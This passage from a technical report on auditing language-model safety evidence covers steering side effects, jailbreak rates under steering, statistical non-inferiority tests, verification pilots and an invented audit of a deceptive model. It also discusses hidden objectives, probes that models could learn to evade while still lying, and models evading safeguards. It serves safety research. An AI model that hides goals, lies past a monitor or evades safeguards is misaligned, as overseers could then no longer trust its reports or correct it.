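Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern, in which many vectors made the models' answers fuller or terser, explained about 64 percent of the variation in the effects. A direction's label may therefore describe only part of what it does. For example, a direction called "initiative" changed 36 other behaviours in the smaller Gemma model, and part of its effect may simply be to make the model write more.

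Similarity between steering directions is a weak predictor of their side effects, although it is commonly used as a shortcut. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 23 percent of the variation in those effects. It can't explain much more, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, but steering towards A often affects B differently than steering towards B affects A. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

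Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, which seems to conflict with the strong relationship that Li and colleagues report. Both results may be right, because the studies measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks, whereas Ong and colleagues scored refusal across six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline harmful requests. But an auditor should not treat low similarity to the refusal direction as evidence that a vector is safe.

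The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose needs no steered text. They train a linear map W to predict activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering along v is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. It was less good at predicting which effects would be largest. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering gave better predictions of that. Forecasts like these can help auditors decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

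### Removing the safety cost

If a side effect comes from one part of a steering vector, an auditor could remove that part and keep the rest. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, but for most models this reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 15 to 25 percent.

Li and Kasneci instead used an optimiser to find the direction to remove, under the two constraints described earlier. They tested corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness vectors against seven types of prompt, six of them jailbreaks. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

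| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The altered vectors kept between 88 and 113 percent of the intended effect on average. Refusals of harmless but alarming questions rose by at most about four points relative to the original vectors. The improvement also held for three kinds of jailbreak not used in the optimisation, so the method probably didn't just learn to block particular wordings.

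This is good evidence that some of the harm steering does to safety is avoidable. But the optimiser only removes harm that someone has already identified and written into its objective. The procedure does not protect everyday morality or political views, for example, so the altered vector needs its own full set of tests.

### Showing that a loss is small

Researchers often report that steering had "no significant effect" on an exam. This can mean only that the exam was too short. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly before and after steering, and the comparison treats the two runs as independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the change is about

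1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The smallest Qwen model in the work by Li and colleagues scored 66.6 percent on MMLU. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference between its score and the steered model's is 9.2 points, so even if the scores were identical, a real fall of about nine points would still be possible. A real fall of five points would go undetected about 82 percent of the time. With all 14,042 questions in the test set, the margin narrows to 1.1 points.

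A non-inferiority test requires evidence that an intervention has not reduced performance by more than an acceptable amount. Before the test, the auditors choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept. The intervention passes only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the change in score lies above the negative of that margin. With a margin of three points, an interval from −2.5 to +1 passes and one from −5 to +3 fails, although neither shows a statistically significant loss.

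An intervention can cause a statistically significant loss and still pass. If the 3.3-point fall under the mirror method came from the full MMLU, its interval would run from about −4.2 to −2.4. That loss would pass with a margin of five points and fail with a margin of three, so auditors must set the margin before testing. The margin should reflect how much the loss would harm users. A developer might well accept a two-point drop on an exam but not a two-point rise in compliance with requests for weapons.

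Asking the same questions before and after steering makes the test much more precise, because most answers don't change. Let b be the number of questions that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The change is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that on 200 questions, an intervention changes 8 answers from right to wrong (b = 8) and 4 from wrong to right (c = 4). The score falls by two points, with an interval from −5.4 to +1.4. If the same results were treated as two independent samples, the interval would be −11.3 to +7.3. Pairing makes the interval much narrower, but the test still fails with a margin of three points because the interval extends below −3. If the same proportions of answers changed in a larger test, about 2,300 questions would be enough to pass.

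Auditors usually run many such tests. If they search the results for any sign of harm, some tests will show a loss by chance, so they need to correct for the number of tests. They don't need this correction if they require the intervention to pass every test, because a lucky result on one can't make up for a failure on another. However, a harmless intervention may then fail a small test by chance.

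### Strength and longer tasks

A dose curve shows more than a test at a single strength, because it plots the intended effect and the side effects at several strengths, including zero. Ideally, the benefit appears at much lower strengths than the damage. If the model lies less only once its answers start to become incoherent, the intervention probably works by breaking the model. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, uniform steering towards compassion lowered MMLU accuracy by about 7 points at the chosen strength, but accuracy fell below 25 percent at higher strengths. As with the choice of layer, auditors should choose the strength using data that they keep out of the final tests.

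A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, which gives errors no chance to build up. In ten-turn conversations under the same uniform steering, the share of four-word sequences repeated within a response rose from about 4 to 18 percent. At high strengths, responses grew from about 360 tokens to 1,000. A multiple-choice exam detects neither the repetition nor the added length. The answers in *SteeringSafety* were at most 64 tokens long, so its results also provide little evidence about long responses.

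Long inputs need separate tests, and the unsteered model must score high enough on them for a decline to be detectable. Siu and colleagues found that steering changed scores by at most 6.1 points on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test with long documents. But Llama scored only 26.1 percent without steering, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The small changes are therefore weak evidence that steering left Llama's long-context reasoning intact.

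In agentic tasks, a model takes many actions in a row, so a small rise in its failure rate per step can greatly reduce the share of tasks it completes. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that fails 1 percent of steps completes 61 percent of tasks. If steering raises the failure rate to 2 percent, the model completes only 36 percent. Tests of agents should therefore measure how many tasks the model completes, because a one-point drop in accuracy per step would fall within the margin allowed on most exams.

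### When a probe only reads

These tests are unnecessary for a probe that only reads activations, because it doesn't change the model's computation or output. The same is true of the natural language autoencoder when it only describes activations.

The exemption ends when the reading is used to change the model or its outputs. If an alarm blocks answers, the developer needs to know how many useful ones it blocks. If an alarm switches on steering, the whole system needs the tests above, as the problems with conditional steering for bias show. Training a model to lower a probe's score is also an intervention, and it may teach the model to avoid detection by the probe while continuing to lie.

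Researchers who steer or ablate a model only to learn how it works, and never deploy the altered version, don't need to preserve its usefulness. They still need to check that it functions, because they can't learn why the original model lied by studying a broken one.

### Side effects in the invented audit

The auditors first steer against the original probe's direction at several strengths. They plot how the effect varies with strength on the 50 deceptive test prompts and on a separate set of exam questions.

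| Strength, relative to the original | Lies | True answers | Incoherent answers | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| One quarter | 45 | 5 | 0 | 66.4% |
| One half | 37 | 12 | 1 | 65.9% |
| Three quarters | 27 | 18 | 5 | 62.8% |
| Full | 15 | 22 | 13 | 55.1% |

At full strength, the intervention lowers the model's exam score by more than 11 points, so the original drop from 50 lies to 15 came with a large loss of ability. At half strength, 12 answers become true and only one becomes incoherent. The auditors choose this strength, set their margins, and run paired tests on new data.

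| Test | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval | Largest harm accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 14,042 questions | 66.6% | 65.9% | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 2-point fall | Pass |
| Coherent long answers, 500 prompts | 99% | 98% | −1.0 (−2.2 to +0.2) | 3-point fall | Pass |
| Questions on long documents, 300 | 71% | 70% | −1.0 (−4.0 to +2.0) | 5-point fall | Pass |
| Agentic tasks completed, 100 | 48% | 44% | −4.0 (−11.3 to +3.3) | 5-point fall | Not shown |
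| Compliance with harmful requests, 300 | 2% | 9% | +7.0 (+4.0 to +10.0) | 3-point rise | Fail |

The agentic test is too small to show whether the model has become a worse agent. The increase in compliance clearly comes from this particular direction and not from the size of the intervention, since random directions of the same length raise compliance by only one point on average.

Steering changed 24 percent of the deceptive answers into true ones, and the five side effects average 2.7 points, which gives a specificity of about 9. The average obscures the most important side effect, which is that the steered model helps with harmful requests more than four times as often. The auditors can therefore report that steering at half strength corrects some lies with little loss of knowledge, but not that it makes the model safer.

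## Thresholds, independent reproduction and the combined standard

The invented audit now has results on data, causes, replication, behaviour and side effects, and they conflict. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a good AUROC can't make up for a rise in compliance with harmful requests. The auditors instead need what engineers call a safety case: a precise claim, a list of everything that must be true for it to hold, and evidence for each item.

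### From results to a claim

"The monitor works" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, on English customer chats with version 1.0 of the model, the probe catches at least 80 percent of lies about product faults and flags at most 0.1 percent of honest answers. That claim depends on five conditions:

1. The labels in the test data are correct.
2. The probe detects such lies in scenarios absent from its training data.
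3. The false positive rate holds on ordinary traffic.
4. Lies in deployment resemble the lies in the test.
5. The deployed model is the version that the auditors tested.

Suppose each of the five conditions has a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, so an argument with many steps can be weak even when each step seems well supported. The auditors should also list what would invalidate the claim, such as a model update, a new language or an untested kind of lie, so that the developer knows when to stop relying on it.

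*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends keeping three separate records rather than merging them into one safety score. The behavioural record covers tasks, attacks, judges and uncertainty. The provenance record gives the exact model version and marks any estimated values. The assurance record states who ran the evaluation, what access they had and how they handled conflicts of interest. The review's own comparison of ten models shows why provenance matters, since 13 of its 70 basic scores are estimates.

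They also want researchers to test whether an internal indicator is reliable, comparable between models and predictive of behaviour before anyone treats it as a safety metric. Comparability matters less for a monitor used on only one model.

### What behaviour cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but conceals. A model that conceals such a goal throughout testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, because tests can observe these directly.

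The argument is strictly true only of perfect concealment. Suppose the auditors think there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass their tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 5 percent. If the tests would expose it 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 2.1 percent

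Behavioural tests therefore give some evidence of absence, but nobody knows how often they would expose a capable model that was trying to hide. Internal evidence has the same limitation, as shown by the altered models that passed a probe's static audit. If an internal audit caught half of the models that the behavioural tests missed, a clean result on both would lower the chance to about 1 percent. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

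One objection is that aviation and medicine manage with performance tests. One response is that engineers in those fields know the main ways their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products will be used. This distinction is fair, since a language model can be given almost any text.

They call a safety claim a "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference from the measurement to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective would be fragile on both counts if the developer inferred it from a private probe that raised no alarms.

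Outsiders often can't repeat an internal audit because they lack access. Seth and Sankarapu rank access in five levels: the model's outputs, supporting documents, partial internal access such as activations, full weights and training data, and powers that only a state has. They compare the level needed to produce the evidence a law requires with the level independent evaluators normally get. They call the shortfall an "audit gap", but Jiang and colleagues use that term for what static audits miss, so "access gap" is clearer.

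### What the law asks for

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary commitments and concluded that governments increasingly require evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Two prominent laws, as written, require less than this.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (activeMind.legal) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report incidents. None of these duties mentions activations or hidden objectives, but the evaluation duty might cover internal audits if they became part of the state of the art.

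California's SB 53 places four main duties on certain developers of frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes only "foreseeable and material" risks, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

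The law comes closest to addressing deception in its list of reportable incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. This rule requires developers to report evasion that someone has discovered, but not to prove that a model has no tendency to deceive.

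California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so Seth and Sankarapu are wrong when they also write that the law has none. Amendments cut this maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The amendments also removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, so only the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, in confidence.

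Their ratings of the two laws are debatable too. They classify both as accepting evidence from behaviour and documents, yet rate the European provision as partly verifiable and the Californian law as beyond what independent evaluators can verify. They rate them differently because they believe SB 53 implies claims about hidden objectives and loss of control. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and acknowledge that many of the instruments may aim to hold developers accountable for their process, not to verify outcomes. The case for internal evidence is therefore stronger if it does not assume that these laws require such evidence. The more realistic danger is that people will treat compliance as proof of something the laws never required.

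### A pilot in six parts

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to find out how much internal evidence an outside verifier can reproduce:

1. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where the verifier can test X on its own held-out data. Their example is refusing detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. Besides refusal rates, the developer supplies three lines of internal evidence. A probe predicts whether a prompt calls for X. A patching experiment identifies components whose ablation makes refusals fall below a threshold. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction, or the mechanism, emerged during that training.
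3. The verifier or another independent body fixes minimum results, or floors, before the evaluation. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out concealment scenarios. The ablation effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal-rate distribution, and the before-and-after difference must be above zero. The parties can agree on stricter floors but not on lower ones.
4. The verifier reruns each line of evidence in a secure enclave, which is hardware that can run the model without revealing its weights. It follows the developer's published code and logs any deviations.
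5. The parties fix a compute limit in advance, such as the equivalent of one day on an Nvidia H100 chip.
6. The verifier publishes a report whether it reproduced all, some or none of the evidence.

Several of these rules would prevent faults found in earlier studies. A verifier with its own data can catch a probe that only recognises the developer's templates. Setting the floors in advance stops the developer from lowering them after seeing the results, and mandatory publication makes failures visible.

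However, the claim form excludes the claims that motivated the pilot. A verifier can't use a held-out set to determine whether a model has a hidden objective, and it can measure refusals without any internal evidence. The three lines could still help explain why a model refuses, and so help predict whether its refusals are likely to survive a new jailbreak. But a pass would provide almost no evidence about hidden objectives.

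The compute limit is ample for probing. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 could process about 240 million tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, or 30,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. But the limit is also meant to stop verifiers from "adversarial fishing", and an adversarial search exposed the altered models that had passed static audits. Verifiers should have a separate compute budget for adversarial searches.

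Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small-scale patching feasible today in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching of models with more than 405 billion parameters is not yet practical in enclaves. Comparisons with the model as it was before safety training are not yet practical either, partly because developers may not want to share that earlier version. One of the three required lines of evidence is therefore out of reach for now, even for a small model.

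### Are the floors justified?

The AUROC floor lies just below the range of 0.96 to 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for deception in one model. It is based on what one method achieved rather than on what safety requires. It also comes from research on deception, while the pilot's own example is refusal.

An AUROC of 0.95 would often be too low for a monitor. Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. Then

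AUROC = Φ(g/√2)

where g is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.33. A threshold that flags 1 percent of honest answers is also 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so it falls exactly at the average score for lies, and the probe misses half of them. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in 200 is genuine.

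The verifier should require the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, not just the measured AUROC, to reach the floor. With 50 lies and 50 honest answers, a measured AUROC of 0.95 has an interval of roughly 0.91 to 0.99. A probe that scores 0.97 would need about 150 examples of each kind to pass.

Whether a probe meets even a strict floor depends on the test data. The invented probe scored 0.98 on the original data and 0.88 after the auditors added truthful sellers, so it would pass a floor of either 0.90 or 0.95 on the original data and fail both on the expanded data. The auditors' choice of honest examples mattered more than which of the two floors they used.

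The ablation floor is ambiguous because Seth and Sankarapu do not define the refusal-rate distribution. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests. The standard deviation across single prompts is √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, so refusals would have to fall by 21 percentage points. Across batches of 100 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.014, so a fall of 2.1 points would be enough. In the invented audit, the unaltered model lied on all 50 prompts, so both standard deviations are zero and any fall would pass.

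A better comparison would be with the spread of effects from random ablations of the same size. Even then, 1.5 standard deviations is a lenient threshold. If those effects are normally distributed, about 7 percent of random ablations would pass, and a developer who tried 20 useless components would have a 75 percent chance of finding at least one that passed.

The remaining floor requires only that the before-and-after difference be above zero, which would happen by chance half the time. The confidence interval should at least exclude zero. The before-and-after test could also reject a correct explanation, because the probe's direction may already exist before safety training begins. For example, a model might learn to recognise requests for weapons in pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and learn to refuse them only later.

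### Are the three lines independent?

Seth and Sankarapu do not treat any one line of evidence as decisive, and argue that agreement between independent lines is more convincing than a single method. The principle is sound, but their three lines are not very independent, because they share a model, the developer's code and probably many of the prompts. The before-and-after comparison can also reuse the probe's direction.

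If each line of evidence had an independent 10 percent chance of supporting a false claim, all three would do so only 0.1 percent of the time. If a fault in the shared prompts also made all three support the false claim in 5 percent of audits, the chance of a false pass would rise to about 5.1 percent, roughly fifty times as high.

With the invented audit's original prompts, for example, all three lines of evidence could have detected the role instead of the lie. Using different teams, prompts and methods of finding directions would make the lines more independent, as would testing on behaviour the developer had not seen.

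### The five-dimension protocol

Barez and colleagues propose a broader protocol. The auditor first defines the model, layers and behaviour and sets criteria for success. The auditor then chooses baselines such as random directions, applies the method with different seeds and settings, and measures the result on five dimensions. The final report covers all five dimensions, any failures and any unexplained behaviour.

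| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between score and effect across prompts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Share of prompts on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Average similarity between runs |
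| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Effect of ablation, compared with random components |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people use it to predict behaviour |

Applying the protocol to the invented audit shows that the auditors never checked whether ablation stopped the lies with the highest probe scores. This test of attribution faithfulness would take almost no extra work because they already have both sets of results. The audit's completeness was also low, because the 15 ablated directions accounted for only 34 percent of the lies.

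Another measure of faithfulness shows why the baselines matter. For a patch from a lying run into an honest one,

recovery = (M_patched − M_honest) / (M_lying − M_honest)

where M is the share of prompts on which the seller denies the fault. For the invented audit's patch, recovery was 0.60, which looks like good evidence until one compares it with 0.56 for the same-answer control.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and that measuring all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. Not every claim needs all five, however. For example, an automatic alarm can work without an explanation that people understand, but an investigator needs one to tell a developer "the model knew this was false."

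The protocol complements the pilot by covering stability, specificity and baselines, which the pilot omits. The pilot contributes fixed minimum thresholds, an outside verifier and a duty to publish. Neither requires a false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so a monitor could satisfy both even if most of its alarms were false.

### Review after publication

Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could submit a certificate from a 72-hour audit, listing the probe's AUROC and the size of the ablation effect. Such a certificate could go out of date within weeks if someone found a fault in the method.

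Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a shared platform where researchers post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper. Useful lessons would become guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the software would lower the claim's rating and alert people who follow that claim.

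The pilot shows how this could help. Seth and Sankarapu support the pilot partly by citing deception probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false positive rate. Someone reading only the pilot would not learn that one of these rates depended on a misplaced threshold that Cooney and colleagues later corrected.

The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues have not tested it. Researchers also get little credit for checking other people's results, so Lan and colleagues suggest rewarding them with public portfolios of reviews and replications. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The numerical ratings they want software to calculate could do the same, because nobody has shown that these would predict which claims hold up. Tracing what a claim depends on would be useful even without the ratings.

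### Objections to the standard

Evidence can be reproducible and still wrong. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the most serious objection to their pilot, because a standard set of internal tests might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. For example, rerunning the invented audit's original code would have reproduced its misleading AUROC exactly. A verifier therefore needs the freedom to design new tests as well as the means to repeat old ones. If internal evidence still can't support a claim, Seth and Sankarapu say governments should ask for a narrower claim rather than accept weaker evidence.

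Developers could also train their models to pass. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could produce a representation that a probe reads easily but that has no role in the model's safety. They argue that three lines of evidence are harder to game than one. Using three lines helps less when the floors are public and the verifier follows the developer's code.

Repeated testing can produce a misleadingly high score even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.92 and each test uses 50 new lies and 50 new honest answers. The probe has about a 15 percent chance of reaching 0.95 on any one test, and about an 80 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten. The pilot requires publication of a failed evaluation, but not of failed rehearsals. The verifier should therefore keep its test data secret, limit the number of attempts and publish that number.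 The developer should disclose whether it used the probe in training or to choose between versions of the model. Ulurmak and Kurban add that nobody can tell whether a score still tracks its target without measuring the target separately, so the verifier also needs a behavioural outcome that the developer did not optimise.

Acting on an early warning should require much less evidence than certifying a model as safe. If an investigation costs C and would prevent a loss of L when the warning is genuine, it is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds C/L. With a cost of $20,000 and a possible loss of $10 million, that threshold is 0.2 percent. The descriptions that led Anthropic to mistranslated training data in Claude Opus 4.6 were too unreliable to support certification, but they cost little to check and turned out to be right. Developers should investigate on weak evidence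 like this, but they should not declare a model safe because the same method found nothing.

A developer that can't rule out a hidden objective can also limit the damage it could do, for example by restricting the model's permissions and checking its actions. These controls are easier to test than internal evidence for now, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that they protect people only while they hold, whereas internal evidence concerns the model itself.

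### Access in practice

Reproducing an internal audit requires the model's activations, and outside evaluators have mostly worked without them. Seth and Sankarapu describe four leading evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, as producing mainly behavioural evidence, although the UK institute has had deeper access to some models.

Access to written reasoning has improved faster. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to two versions of the model, its raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, but not activations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.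 The pilot's publication rule would not allow a developer to require such approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims.

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories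 agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

If those tools include the ones Anthropic uses to read activations, METR could reproduce an internal finding, which is impossible through an ordinary API. Information about model architecture can be redacted. Auditors normally report which layer they read, so redaction could remove details that other researchers need.

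According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Anthropic publishes internal evidence from its own audits, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Such findings are fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's definition until an independent party can reproduce them, however carefully the company checked them.

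### Scoring the invented audit

The combined standard sets different requirements for each of the five claims. Outsiders must also reproduce any claim that a developer makes publicly, and they must be free to add tests and publish failures. No outsider has reproduced the invented audit, so even its best scores are provisional.

| Claim | Evidence required | What the invented audit found | Score |
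|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Several kinds of lie, closely matched truthful answers, separate data for choosing settings, and a confidence interval | AUROC of 0.88 for role-played lies, 0.85 for instructed lies and 0.58 for lies that please the user | Supported for role-played and instructed lies only |
| The model uses it when it lies | Ablation and patching before the answer, matched controls, stated assumptions, and replication in any other model the claim covers | Ablating 15 directions stopped 17 of 50 lies, against 1 for random directions; patching did not beat its control; one of two other models showed a similar ablation effect | Partly supported, for some role-played lies |
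| A monitor will work in deployment | Detection and false positive rates at a fixed threshold, on ordinary traffic and the deployed version; comparison with reading the transcript | False alarms on 24 percent of truthful sellers; no test on ordinary traffic; worse than a transcript reader who knows the facts | Not shown |
| Steering makes the model safer | Benefit at a strength that preserves ability, matched controls, and margins fixed in advance for capabilities and other safety behaviour | At half strength, 12 of 50 lies became true answers, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 2 to 9 percent | Failed |
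| The model has no hidden deceptive tendency | No available test is sufficient; a narrower claim needs realistic behavioural tests, planted tendencies, and adversarial search of the activations | The model lied in 80 of 200 scenarios without instruction; the auditors found three of four planted tendencies, which guessing could explain | Unsupported; even the narrower claim fails |
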